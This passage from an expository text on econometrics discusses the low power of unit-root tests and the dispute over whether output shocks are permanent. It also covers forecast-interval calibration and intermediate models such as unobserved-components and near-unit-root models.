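The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is false. In the same simulations, the ADF test alone had a power of 11% with 50 observations, 36% with 100 and 91% with 200. With 50 observations it therefore failed to detect stationarity in 89% of trials, even though deviations in that process shrink by half in a little over four periods. These tests included a constant but no trend. Estimating a trend, which is necessary for a growing series, reduces power further.

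Many technology series have far fewer than 50 observations. For 16 annual observations, the 5% critical value with a trend is about −3.7. A rough calculation from the approximate distribution of the estimated coefficient gives the basic Dickey–Fuller test a power of about 60% when deviations from the trend are independent, which is the easiest case. When half of each deviation carries over into the next year, the power falls to about 10%, only slightly above the 5% rate at which the test is designed to reject true random walks.

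Collecting the data more often adds little power. In large-sample theory, power depends mainly on the product T·(1 − φ), which measures the length of the record relative to how long deviations last. With fifty annual observations (T = 50) and φ = 0.85, the product is 7.5. Quarterly data for the same fifty years would raise T to 200, but φ would rise to about 0.96, leaving the product at about 8. An analyst needs more years of data, because a longer record gives the series more chances to leave its trend and return.

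Results for American output fit this pattern. *Further Investigation of the Uncertain Unit Root in GNP* reports that a more powerful version of the ADF test and a test of trend stationarity were inconclusive on post-war quarterly data. On annual data for 1869–1986, the first test rejected the unit root and the second did not reject trend stationarity.

Another approach is to skip the test and look at the estimated coefficient, but least squares underestimates it in short samples. Rudebusch simulated 10,000 stationary series of 160 observations with a true coefficient of 0.95. The average estimate was 0.90, and 89% of the estimates were too low. He gives an approximate formula for the bias when the regression includes a trend, −(2 + 4φ)/T. For 16 observations and a true coefficient of 0.9, the bias is −0.35, so the average estimate would be about 0.55. The analyst would expect shocks to halve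 in about a year when they really take six or seven. (The formula is rough for so short a sample, and for Rudebusch's longer series it slightly understates the bias.)

Stock (1991), in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series*, recommends reporting a range for the coefficient instead of only testing whether it equals 1. The ranges he calculated for the series Nelson and Plosser had studied were typically wide. A forecaster learns much more from a range that includes both 0.85 and 1 than from "the test did not reject a unit root".

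### When low power matters

A test's low power matters less when the forecast horizon is short. A forecaster looking five years ahead loses almost nothing if the test cannot distinguish a coefficient of 0.99 from 1.

With 50 annual observations and a coefficient φ of 0.9, T·(1 − φ) is 5, so the test has even less power than in Amano and van Norden's simulations. If shocks have a variance of 1 and there is no estimation error, the variance of the forecast error is about 3.4 at five years, compared with 5 for a random walk. At twenty years it is about 5.2, compared with 20. Failing to reject a unit root is therefore fairly harmless for a five-year forecast but serious for a twenty-year one.

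Defenders of unit-root tests argued that low power arises only in harmless cases, where the TS model returns to trend so slowly that nobody would notice. Rudebusch tested this by fitting both models to the same American output data. In his TS model, 85% of a shock had disappeared after five years, while in his DS model the shock grew to about 1.6 times its original size and stayed there. He then generated 10,000 artificial series from each model and applied the ADF test to all of them.

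The DS model produced a statistic of −2.98 or lower in 15% of its samples, and the TS model produced one of −2.98 or higher in 22%, so the observed value was not unusual under either model. Correcting the coefficients for small-sample bias made the TS model more persistent, with 37% of a shock left after five years, but the two percentages barely changed (15% and 24%). Even with about 160 observations, the test could not distinguish between two models with very different predictions for the next five years.

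### Why no finite sample can settle the question

Cochrane (1991) argues in *A critique of the application of unit root tests* that longer series and better tests cannot completely solve these problems, because for any finite sample, some trend-stationary process and some difference-stationary process fit about equally well.

His argument rests on the fact that any DS series is the sum of a random walk and a stationary series, and the random-walk part can be as small as you like. Suppose a series has independent deviations from a fixed trend, with a standard deviation of 5%. Adding a random walk with yearly steps of 0.1% makes the series DS, since those steps never fade. But after 50 years they add up to a standard deviation of only 0.7%, which nobody could detect among deviations of 5%. The two parts would become equally large only after 2,500 years.

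A TS series can also closely resemble a DS one. If the coefficient of a random walk falls from 1 to 0.999, the series becomes TS, but 95% of a shock remains after 50 years. Cochrane shows more generally that for any DS series and any finite number of autocorrelations, there is a TS series whose yearly changes match all of them, so the models differ only in what happens at an infinite horizon.

This limits the power of every unit-root test. For any TS process, there is a DS process that produces almost the same samples, so a test must reject the unit root about equally often in both. If a test rejects the unit root at most 5% of the time for every DS process, its power against any TS process therefore cannot be much above 5%. Stephen Blough, whom Cochrane cites, made an argument of this kind in a 1988 working paper, *On the impossibility of testing for unit roots and cointegration in finite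 samples*, and published on it in 1992.

Actual tests do better because they exclude some processes in advance. The Dickey–Fuller test assumes an autoregression of known, finite order. Alternatively, the analyst can test whether the random-walk part exceeds some minimum size. Cochrane does not object to such restrictions, but he wants analysts to recognize that the answer depends on them. Amano and van Norden's series in which 80% of each shock reversed violate the Dickey–Fuller assumption. They contain a small random walk and a lot of noise, and the ADF test rejected the true unit root up to seven times as often as it should have.

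Cochrane adds that it is hard to find economic questions that depend on whether the coefficient is exactly 1. His one example is whether the stock market is in a bubble. If dividend growth and discount rates are stationary, the price-dividend ratio has a unit root only when there is a bubble. For counterexamples, he cites Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum's 1990 paper on American output, subtitled "Do we know, and do we care?"

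A forecaster can check whether a fixed line or a random walk forecasts a series better at a given horizon, so the choice between them is not arbitrary even when the two are observationally equivalent. Whether the series has a unit root is a separate question, which the forecaster cannot check. In the example with 0.1% steps, the series has a unit root, yet the fixed trend is an excellent forecasting model for the next 50 years. Similarly, a random walk forecasts very well when the coefficient is 0.999, although that series has no unit root.

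### Testing as a way to choose a forecast

Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compare three forecasting strategies. The first is to always difference the data and use a random walk with drift. The second is to never difference and fit a trend with autoregressive deviations. The third, pretesting, is to use a Dickey–Fuller test to choose between the first two.

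They simulated series with growth and shocks like those of quarterly American output, using coefficients of 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 1. Samples ranged from 25 to 1,000 observations and forecasts from 1 to 100 periods ahead. They ran 20,000 trials and compared the mean squared errors of the three strategies.

Neither fixed strategy was always better. Differencing always forecast more accurately when the coefficient was 1, and the trend model always did when it was 0.5. For coefficients in between, there is no unit root and the trend model is the true one, but which model forecast better depended on the sample size. With a coefficient of 0.99, the trend model needed more than about 600 observations to become even slightly more accurate. With 0.97, differencing was better in small samples and the trend model in large ones, and in both cases the advantage tended to increase with the forecast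 horizon.

The trend model does badly in small samples because its estimated coefficient is too low, so it predicts too quick a return to trend. Occasionally the estimate is above 1, and the forecast then moves away from the trend without limit. Diebold and Kilian replaced these explosive forecasts with forecasts from the random walk, which made the trend model much more accurate in small samples but did not change the overall pattern. They describe differencing as insurance against these estimation problems, and in small samples its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

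Pretesting was at least as accurate as always differencing at almost all sample sizes and horizons. The test's low power helps because, when the coefficient is close to 1 or the sample is small, the test seldom rejects a unit root and the forecaster uses the random walk, which is often the better choice. The test usually does reject when the coefficient is far below 1 and the sample is large enough, so the forecaster avoids the large errors that differencing would cause.

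The results were less one-sided when pretesting was compared with the trend model. Pretesting did worse mainly when the coefficient was 0.9 or 0.97, the sample was small or moderate, and the horizon was long. In those cases, the data were sufficient to estimate the trend model reasonably well, but the test still failed to reject the unit root.

Diebold and Kilian repeated the comparison with series modeled on 125 years of American output per head, using samples of 40 to 160 annual observations. When the coefficient was 0.97 or higher, pretesting gave better forecasts than the trend model at every horizon and sample size. With a coefficient of 0.9, it did better only in samples of up to about 70 observations, and with 0.5 the two did equally well. They recommend pretesting for annual series of up to 70 observations, and for longer ones that are likely to be highly persistent. They also cite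 Stock and Watson's study of actual macroeconomic series, in which autoregressive models chosen by pretests tended to forecast well.

The simulations make the choice easier than it is in practice. Every series had a straight trend that never shifted and a single autoregressive coefficient, and the forecaster knew how many lags to use. Diebold and Kilian list these limitations and note that the 5% significance level is arbitrary. A different level might produce better forecasts.

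For a series of 20 or 30 observations, pretesting also nearly always leads to differencing, unless deviations from the trend fade very quickly. Forecasters who do not want to commit to either model can use a model that keeps the coefficient slightly below 1.

Diebold and Kilian also scored only the point forecasts. In the earlier example with 16 observations and independent deviations, the DS model's main fault was that its interval was far too wide. The rough calculation above suggests that a pretest would choose that model about 40% of the time.

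## The dispute over economic output

Economists used both models for national output long before anyone formally tested one against the other. In the 1960s and 1970s, as Stock recounts in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, time-series specialists usually worked with changes in economic series, on the basis of simple diagnostics. Macroeconomists studying recessions often drew a trend line through output instead and tried to explain the deviations from it. In 1982, Nelson and Plosser tested the two models against each other by applying the Dickey–Fuller test to a wide set of American data.

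### Fourteen American series

Nelson and Plosser studied 14 annual series ending in 1970, each about 60 to 120 years long. The series included real output, employment, prices, wages, the money stock, stock prices and the unemployment rate. They rejected a unit root only for unemployment. For the other 13 series, they could not rule out that at least part of every shock was permanent.

Nelson and Plosser went on to argue that most fluctuations in output come from the supply side, for example from changes in technology. As *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?* (Campbell and Mankiw, 1987) explains, many traditional theories held that changes in demand, such as a tightening of monetary policy, cause most fluctuations, and that their effect on output is temporary. If fluctuations are largely permanent, at least one of those beliefs is wrong. Nelson and Plosser rejected the first, but Campbell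 and Mankiw pointed out that an economist could reject the second instead. A slump in demand might do lasting damage if, say, firms innovate less during recessions.

Either way, the argument requires evidence that much of a typical shock lasts. A low-power test's failure to reject a unit root is not enough.

### One break in the trend

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, found another weakness in the evidence. The standard test compares a random walk with a single straight line, but the true trend might be a line that shifted once. Perron therefore allowed one break under both the unit-root hypothesis and the alternative. In the Nelson–Plosser data, he modeled the break as a sudden drop in level at the 1929 crash. In a separate series, postwar quarterly output, he modeled it as a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock.

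Perron rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 series when he included the 1929 break, and he also rejected it for postwar output. He interpreted fluctuations as stationary around the trend, with only the shocks of 1929 and 1973 having lasting effects.

An ignored break can mislead the test. Suppose a series grows 4% a year for 40 years and 2% a year for the next 40. Its deviations from this bent trend are independent from year to year, with a standard deviation of 2%, so no shock lasts into the following year. A single straight line fitted to all 80 years has a slope of about 3%, too flat for the first half and too steep for the second. The series starts roughly 20% below the line, climbs to roughly 20% above it by the middle, and ends roughly 20% below it.

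Each year's gap is therefore close to the previous year's. A regression would put the autoregressive coefficient at about 0.97, which implies that the effect of a shock takes about 20 years to halve. A longer record makes the problem worse, because the gaps created by the wrong line keep growing while the true deviations stay the same size. This is why the standard test fails even with unlimited data, as Perron showed.

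A drop in level has a similar but weaker effect. If the same 80-year series had constant growth and a single 26% fall in the middle, the estimated coefficient would be about 0.84. In both cases the series has one permanent change and 80 temporary ones, and a model with a single trend line must use the same coefficient for all of them.

### Who chose the date?

Perron's tests treated the break dates as chosen independently of the data. But before he ran them, he knew about the crash and the oil shock, and roughly what output had done after each. Among 80 or 100 possible dates, some will by chance make a random walk look like a trend line with a break, and an analyst who picks the date after looking at the series is likely to pick one of those.

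Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root Hypothesis*, made the search for a break date part of the test. Their procedure tries each possible date, keeps the one least favorable to the unit root, and uses critical values that allow for the search. For a drop in level, the large-sample 5% value is −4.80, compared with Perron's −3.76 for a known date in the middle of the sample. A statistic of −4.3 would therefore reject the unit root by his value but not by theirs. When they re-examined his data, they found weaker evidence against the unit root than he had for many of the series, but stronger evidence against it for several.

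Zivot and Andrews's test allows a break if the series is trend-stationary but not if it has a unit root, so a large one-time shift in a random walk may lead the test to wrongly reject the unit root. Other researchers allowed two breaks at estimated dates and found more evidence against the unit root than Zivot and Andrews had, but less than Perron had. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, applied tests with unknown break dates to postwar output in seven countries and could not reject the unit root in five, including the United States.

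Accepting the breaks does not restore the old idea that output returns to its trend line. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, studied long-run output across countries and found that including a break made it easier to reject the unit root. Most countries had grown steadily for several decades until a sudden, large fall in output. They then grew at roughly double their earlier rate for decades, continuing well after they had passed their old path.

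A forecaster using Perron's model doesn't know when the trend will next break. Perron's result depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the ordinary process that generates output. That may be a reasonable way to describe the past, but a forecast for the next 30 years has to allow for another such event. Suppose the logarithm of output has a 2% chance each year of permanently rising or falling by 0.3. This possibility adds 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 a year to the forecast variance, the same as a random walk with yearly steps of about 4%. A trend that breaks at unpredictable times therefore also produces permanent shocks, though they are larger and less frequent than those of the random walk.

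### Measuring how much of a shock lasts

Campbell and Mankiw wanted to shift the argument from whether a unit root exists to how much it matters. If output is 1% lower than you expected from its past values, how much should you lower your forecast for five or ten years ahead? The answer depends on the long-run effect of a shock, which is 1 for a random walk and 0 for any trend-stationary model.

They modeled growth in a way that still allowed a full return to trend, rather than starting with a fitted trend line, because of the small-sample bias described earlier. For a random walk of 100 quarterly observations, the typical estimate of the coefficient is 0.91, which would imply that only 2% of a shock remains after ten years.

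The simplest case shows how this works. Suppose that a share ρ of any surprise in growth carries over into the next period's growth. A 1% surprise then changes the level by 1% at first, by 1 + ρ after one period, by 1 + ρ + ρ² after two, and eventually by

long-run effect = 1 / (1 − ρ)

When ρ is 0, the series is a random walk and a shock's long-run effect is 1. A ρ of 0.3 gives 1.43, so the shock grows before it settles, and a negative ρ gives an effect below 1. With moving-average terms, which let a past shock affect growth directly, the effect can fall to zero, as it does in a trend-stationary series.

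Campbell and Mankiw fitted 16 such models to quarterly American output for 1947–85, with up to three terms of each kind. In most of them, the effect of a 1% surprise settled between 1.3% and 1.9% after about two years and stayed there. In three of the more elaborate models, the effect died out slowly, with 40–60% of the surprise still present after five years.

Each of those three exceptions also had a second set of coefficients that fitted almost equally well but implied a permanent effect larger than 1. It was therefore hard to tell from the data whether the long-run effect was zero or above 1. Campbell and Mankiw accepted that they could not reject a return to trend after twenty years. Their evidence is much stronger for horizons of a few years, at which both sets of estimates imply that much of the shock persists.

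The results also depended heavily on the period. The table gives their estimates for annual output from 1869 to 1984, with standard errors.

| Model of yearly growth | Long-run effect of a 1% surprise |
|---|---|
| One autoregressive term | 1.16 (0.10) |
| Three autoregressive terms | 0.96 (0.13) |
| Three moving-average terms | 0.85 (0.13) |
| Two autoregressive terms, one moving-average term | 0.14 (0.26) |
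| Two autoregressive terms, two moving-average terms | 0.16 (0.25) |

The last two models fit considerably better than those with effects near 1. For the longer record, these better models imply that a shock's lasting effect is about 15% of its initial size, compared with more than 100% in most of the postwar models. Campbell and Mankiw attributed the difference largely to the years before 1929 and advised caution, because Christina Romer had recently challenged the standard output figures for that period.

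### Cochrane's variance ratio

John Cochrane reached the low-persistence conclusion by a route that needs no model of growth. His measure uses the different rates at which the two models accumulate uncertainty:

V(k) = variance of k-year changes / (k × variance of one-year changes)

The variance ratio is the variance of changes over k years divided by k times the variance of one-year changes. In a random walk, the variance of changes grows in proportion to k, so the ratio is 1 at every k. In a trend-stationary series whose deviations from trend are independent with variance σ², the variance of changes is 2σ² at every k, so the ratio is 1/k. In a series that combines a random walk with temporary deviations, the ratio approaches the random walk's share of the variance of one-year changes as k grows.

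Cochrane applied the measure to output per head since 1869 and argued that output was much less persistent than others had claimed. Campbell and Mankiw applied the same measure to total output and obtained a ratio of 0.59 with a ten-year window and 0.08 with a sixty-year window.

Part of that decline comes from bias in the estimate. The estimate is too low even for a random walk, because long changes overlap heavily and the analyst has to subtract the average growth of the same sample. In Campbell and Mankiw's simulations, the estimate for a random walk averages about (T − k)/T. With T = 115 yearly changes, that is about 0.91 at k = 10 years and 0.48 at k = 60. The actual figures are well below both, so the bias does not explain all of the decline.

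Splitting the record gives the same contrast as before, with a ten-year ratio of 0.29 for 1869–1929 and 0.71 for 1930–84. On postwar quarterly data, the ratio starts well above 1 and falls below 1 for windows of ten years or more, but it is always above the value expected of a random walk in a sample of that size.

Part of the apparent disagreement between the two sides arises because their measures are on different scales. V is a ratio of variances, and its square root is a lower bound on Campbell and Mankiw's long-run effect. A V of 0.59 therefore corresponds to a long-run effect of at least 0.77, and a V of 0.08 to an effect of at least 0.28.

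High persistence is also weaker evidence about the causes of recessions than Nelson and Plosser hoped. Suppose output is the sum of a supply-driven trend and an unrelated temporary cycle, and V is at least 1. If trend growth is independent from year to year, there can be no cycle. But if 30% of a change in trend growth carries over into the next period, changes in the cycle can have up to 86% as much variance as changes in the trend, according to Campbell and Mankiw's formula.

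In *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, Rudebusch (1992) re-examined the Nelson–Plosser series. He fitted a unit-root model and a trend-stationary model to each, corrected the coefficients for small-sample bias, and worked out how the test statistics would behave under both models. For many of the series, the two models implied very different responses to a shock, yet the tests did little to distinguish them, so a century of data was consistent with either full recovery or none. His later study of postwar quarterly output, described earlier, had the same result.

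### The recovery forecast of 2009

In early 2009, during a deep recession, the Obama administration published a forecast of real US output for its budget. It expected output to fall 1.2% in 2009 and then grow 3.2%, 4.0%, 4.6% and 4.2% in the next four years, which would put output in 2013 about 15.6% above its 2008 level. The administration's economists defended the fast growth by arguing that economies rebound after recessions.

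Mankiw objected to the forecast on his blog in March 2009. He argued that it assumed output was trend-stationary, which his work with Campbell gave reason to doubt. If much of the fall in output was permanent, the sensible forecast was ordinary growth from a lower level.

Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that this ignored what everyone knew about the state of the economy. Krugman distinguished weak growth caused by a productivity slowdown, which might well last, from weak growth caused by a recession that leaves workers and factories idle. He pointed out that unemployment has no unit root. When it is high, it tends to fall, and output grows unusually fast while it does. Mankiw offered Krugman a bet on whether output in 2013 would exceed the 15.6% figure, but Krugman did not take it.

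Krugman's objection is statistically sound. Campbell and Mankiw's estimate uses only past output, so it averages over every kind of shock that has hit the economy. A forecaster who also sees the unemployment rate may be able to tell which kind has just occurred. The 1987 paper therefore does not rule out a predictable rebound after a particular recession.

Mankiw was much closer to the actual outcome. Output fell by about 2.6% in 2009 and then grew by a little over 2% a year, which left it only about 6% above its 2008 level in 2013. Unemployment fell from 10% in October 2009 to 5% at the end of 2015, but the rapid growth expected to accompany that fall did not occur, because many people had left the labor force and productivity grew slowly.

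But the difference-stationary forecast was also too high. If output had matched the administration's figure for 2009 and then grown for four years at 3%, the postwar average, it would have been about 11% above its 2008 level in 2013. So a permanent shock explains only part of the shortfall. The recession was deeper than forecasters realized in early 2009, and trend growth may also have slowed, since the population was aging and productivity growth had begun to decline before the crisis.

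In the next recession, American output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, but by 2023 it was close to the path that forecasters had expected before the pandemic. Someone who had learned from 2009 to treat every fall as permanent would have been badly wrong. Krugman's distinction between kinds of shock explains this recovery better, because closing businesses for a few months leaves most of an economy's capacity intact.

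Each recession provides roughly one observation of what happens after a large shock, so even a clear result cannot settle the dispute. Judging the models as forecasting tools requires many forecasts from many series.

### Which model has forecast better?

Franses and Kleibergen (1996), in *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data*, ran this comparison on the 14 series at the center of the dispute, extended to 1988. They fitted both a unit-root model and an autoregressive model with a trend to each series up to 1952, 1970 and 1976, then forecast the remaining 36, 18 and 12 years, for a total of 42 comparisons.

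For forecasts one year ahead, the unit-root model was significantly more accurate in 22 of the 42 cases and the trend model in one, with no significant difference in the other 19. When the models forecast the whole remaining period from its starting point, the unit-root model did better in 26 of the 42. Franses and Kleibergen could not test these longer-range results for significance, because the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated.

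They also re-estimated both models every year from 1952 onward, which allowed each to adapt. The unit-root model then performed significantly better for six series and the trend model for one, with no clear difference for the other seven.

The unit-root model succeeded most clearly with wages, the general price level and output measured in current prices. Results were mixed for real output, the main subject of the dispute. In the long-range forecasts, the unit-root model predicted real output better than the trend model over 12 and 36 years, but over 18 years the better model depended on how the errors were measured. The trend model predicted industrial production better over all three periods.

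Franses and Kleibergen think the most likely explanation for their results is that trends shifted during the forecast period, and they do not conclude that the series have unit roots. After a shift, a fixed trend line keeps making the same error, while a unit-root model forecasts from the latest observation. Forecasters therefore have a reason to prefer the unit-root model even if Perron was right about the past. The comparison covers only point forecasts, so it does not show whether either model's forecast intervals contained the actual values at the stated rate.

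Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested forecast intervals for averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They used 136 series, most of them about 150 years long, covering 10 economic variables in 7 to 18 countries each. Starting with 48 years of data, they calculated 68% intervals, moved forward one year, and repeated the process to the end of the record. If a model is well calibrated, its intervals should contain 68% of outcomes.

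For variables that grow, such as output per head, they forecast average growth. This is equivalent to forecasting the level, because average growth over ten years, multiplied by ten, gives the total change in the level's logarithm. Their simplest model treats each year's growth as independent, which makes the level a random walk with drift. Another model lets part of an unusual year's growth carry over into the next. Shocks to the level are permanent in both models. The table gives median coverage for the 92 series whose growth rates or returns seemed stationary.

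| Model of yearly growth | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from year to year | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Partly carried over | 70% | 66% | 54% |

Random-walk intervals were on the whole too narrow, although they are often criticized as absurdly wide. Much of the shortfall comes from inflation, money growth and population growth, in which high years tend to follow high years, a pattern the simplest model ignores. Lunsford and West report that the simplest model did about as well as the better-calibrated ones at a ten-year horizon for output per head, productivity and stock returns, whose growth carries over very little from one year to the next.

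Allowing for carry-over made the typical ten-year interval 42% wider, and the wider intervals contained the actual outcome at a rate much closer to the stated probability. Lunsford and West also scored the intervals with a measure that penalizes both excess width and misses, and the two models scored about the same.

They did not test a fixed trend line, but the formulas given earlier indicate how it would have compared. If a forecaster fits a line to 48 observations from a random walk and treats the deviations as independent, the stated interval is a little over half as wide as the random walk's at ten years and a third as wide at 25 years. Where the random walk's intervals were too narrow, the line's would usually have been far worse.

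Lunsford and West also cite a 2007 study by Granger and Jeon, who used a random walk with drift to forecast the logarithm of output 10 and 15 years ahead. The outcome almost always fell inside the 90% interval, so the random walk's intervals have performed fairly well for output at horizons of about a decade.

None of the six models that Lunsford and West tried was well calibrated for forecasts 50 years ahead. There is also very little evidence at that range. A country's record contains about ten separate ten-year periods to forecast, but only four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. Adding more countries helps less than it would if their histories were independent, because they share wars and depressions.

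## Models between the two extremes

Every shock is temporary in the trend-stationary model and permanent in a random walk. A real series can easily contain both kinds. For example, the true level may change permanently while errors in measuring it last only a year. Several models allow both, but each has at least one more parameter to estimate, which is a problem for a series of 15 to 30 observations.

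### A moving level observed with noise

The unobserved-components model separates the true level of a series from the measurement of it. The true level, x(t), follows a random walk with drift, and the observed value is the true level plus noise:

x(t) = x(t−1) + μ + n(t)

y(t) = x(t) + e(t)

The steps n(t) have standard deviation K. The noise e(t) has standard deviation σ and is independent from year to year. If K is 0, the true level is a straight line and the model is the TS model with independent deviations. If σ is 0, the model is the random walk with drift.

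The forecaster sees only y(t), whose yearly change is

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + n(t) + e(t) − e(t−1)

The three random terms are independent, so

variance of the observed changes = K² + 2σ²

The noise e(t) enters this year's change with a plus sign and next year's with a minus sign. A measurement that is too high by chance therefore produces a rise followed by a fall. The covariance between neighboring changes is −σ², which gives

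first autocorrelation = −σ² / (K² + 2σ²)

The correlation between changes in consecutive years is −0.5 when there is only noise and 0 when there is no noise. Changes two or more years apart have no terms in common, so they are uncorrelated.

The variance and first autocorrelation of the changes are enough to calculate K and σ. In the earlier example with 16 observations, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.3, so their variance was 0.09. If their first autocorrelation is −0.4, σ² is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 and K² is 0.09 − 0.072 = 0.018. A forecaster who ignored the noise would use 0.09 for K², five times the correct value.

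The same split determines how far a forecast should follow the latest observation. Each year the forecaster moves the estimated level from its expected value toward the new observation by a share g:

estimated level = expected value + g·(observation − expected value)

Let P be the variance of the forecaster's error about the level just before the observation arrives. The best share is g = P/(P + σ²). After the observation the variance falls to g·σ², and the next step adds K², so P = g·σ² + K². Combining the two equations gives, for a long record,

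g² / (1 − g) = K²/σ²

With K² = 0.018 and σ² = 0.036, the ratio is 0.5 and g is 0.5. For the series that was expected to reach 100 but came in at 80, the estimated level falls half of the way in logarithms, to 89.4. With 10% growth, the forecast is 98.4 for next year and 144 for year 5, compared with year-5 forecasts of 161 under TS with independent deviations and 129 under DS. The TS model with a coefficient of 0.5 also forecasts 98.4 for next year, but then keeps returning toward the old line and reaches 160 by year 5. The unobserved-components forecast recovers half of the shortfall immediately and then runs parallel to the old line in logarithms.

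The next table shows how the split affects the weight on the latest observation and the 95% interval ten years ahead. The observed changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 in every row, and the forecaster knows the drift.

| K/σ | First autocorrelation | Weight on latest observation | Ten-year 95% factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TS) | −0.50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.22 | −0.49 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 0.71 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
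| 1.4 | −0.25 | 0.73 | 3.9 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 5.5 |
| No noise (DS) | 0 | 1 | 6.4 |

It is hard to tell from a short series which row applies. With 15 changes, the standard error of the first autocorrelation is about 1/√15, or 0.26, so the whole table spans only about two standard errors. Distinguishing −0.25 from 0 at the usual two standard errors requires about 64 changes. With 15 changes and a true autocorrelation of −0.25, roughly a quarter of samples will give an estimate above 0 or below −0.5, where no values of K and σ fit. Estimation software then usually sets one of them to zero and reports a pure random walk or a pure trend line.

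Repeated measurements of the same year's value help much more than a few extra years, because they give a direct estimate of σ. This matters for noisy measures such as AI evaluations. The model cannot produce positive autocorrelation, which is common in technology costs.

### A drift that wanders

So far the drift has been a constant. In the local linear trend model it follows a random walk of its own, with steps z(t) of standard deviation D:

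x(t) = x(t−1) + μ(t−1) + n(t)

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + z(t)

The observation equation stays the same. A step in the drift raises or lowers growth in every later year, so its effect on the level keeps accumulating. A step that occurs one year from now has affected h − 1 years of growth by the time the forecast horizon arrives, a step two years from now has affected h − 2, and so on. If the forecaster knows the current level and drift, the variance of the error in forecasting the true level is

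h·K² + D²·[1² + 2² + … + (h−1)²] = h·K² + D²·h(h − 1)(2h − 1)/6

At long horizons, the second term is about D²·h³/3, so it eventually exceeds both the h term from accumulated shocks and the h² term from an estimated drift, however small D is.

Suppose K is 0.3, D is 0.05 and there is no measurement noise. If growth is now 0.5 a year in logarithms, or 65%, then after ten years a drift one standard deviation higher would mean growth of 93% a year, and one standard deviation lower would mean 41%. The table gives the 95% factors.

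| Years ahead | Fixed drift | Wandering drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 15 | 9.8 | 48 |

A plain random walk with drift can therefore badly understate uncertainty at long horizons. The table also understates uncertainty for the wandering-drift model, because it treats the current drift as known exactly. A very long record is enough to pin down a fixed drift, but growth from decades ago is little help in estimating the current value of a drift that wanders. Having to estimate that value raises the ten-year factor to about 34, even with an unlimited record.

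Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, estimated that the growth rate of the American population is close to a random walk. Their basic 67% interval for average population growth widens from 0.6–1.0% a year over the next decade to 0.4–1.3% over the next 75 years. For output per head, whose growth rate is much less persistent, the interval narrows from 1.1–3.0% to 1.5–2.4% over the same horizons because good and bad years offset each other. Across countries, Lunsford and West's median estimate of the share of one year's unusual growth that carries over into the next was 0.81 for population but only 0.10 for labor productivity.

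Detecting a wandering drift takes a long record. A simple check compares average growth in the two halves of the sample. With K at 0.3 and D at 0.05, testing that difference at the 5% level would detect the wandering about 11% of the time with 15 changes and 26% with 30, even if the forecaster knew K. Yet the same amount of wandering raised the 15-year factor from 10 to 48.

An unrestricted estimate of D from 15 to 30 observations can easily be too low or too high. It is often zero, which gives a fixed drift and a narrower interval again. If it is too high, the forecast extends the growth rate of a few fast years indefinitely. Another option is to let the drift return slowly to a long-run average. The variance then eventually grows in proportion to h again, but the forecaster also has to estimate that average and the speed of return.

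### Shocks that fade slowly

Another compromise keeps the fixed trend line but lets the series return to it very slowly. Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, uses the standard near-unit-root model, which ties the autoregressive coefficient to the length of the record:

φ = 1 + c/T, with c zero or negative

When c is −5, the coefficient φ is 0.75 with 20 observations and 0.95 with 100. In both cases, less than a tenth of a shock remains after half the length of the record. The power of unit-root tests depends on T·(1 − φ), which equals −c.

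Making the coefficient depend on T gives useful approximations when the record is too short to show whether shocks fade slowly or not at all. Ordinary large-sample theory assumes that the record is long enough to tell the two apart, which forecasters of short series cannot assume. The dependence on T is a mathematical device and does not imply that a real series changes its behavior when someone collects more data.

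Hansen compared a forecaster who estimates the trend and the coefficient with one who imposes a unit root. He measured the average squared error in each one's estimate of the next period's expected growth. If the series is a random walk, the error is about 7.3 times as large for the forecaster who estimates the trend and the coefficient. As c falls, the error from imposing the unit root grows, but it remains the smaller of the two until c reaches about −8.5.

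That threshold corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.58 with 20 observations and about 0.72 with 30. These conversions are rough because the result comes from large-sample theory. They still suggest that, with 20 observations, imposing a false unit root gives better one-year forecasts unless deviations from the trend halve within little more than a year.

The result does not apply to a 20-year forecast, where the exact coefficient matters much more. Correcting the estimated coefficient for its downward bias helps somewhat. *Forecasting using the trend model with autoregressive errors* (2005) found that no single estimator was best in simulations, but one with a bias correction gave the best forecasts for five of six macroeconomic series.

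### Forecasting long-run averages directly

Müller and Watson forecast average growth over the next h years without choosing among these models. They use only the slow movements in past growth, because short-run fluctuations can mislead a forecaster about the long run.

The mean and a small number of weighted averages, usually 12, summarize the record. The weights follow cosine waves. The first wave runs from positive to negative over the whole sample, so its average compares early growth with late growth. The second compares the two ends with the middle, and later waves capture faster cycles. With 65 years of data, the twelfth wave has a period of about 11 years. *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (2026) applies the same averages to monthly temperatures from 308 weather stations, which removes the seasons and leaves the long cycles and trends.

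The sizes of these averages show how persistent growth is. If growth is independent from year to year, the averages all have about the same variance. If growth is persistent, the first few tend to be larger than the rest.

In the independent case, the interval for average growth is

mean growth ± t·s·√(1/h + 1/m)

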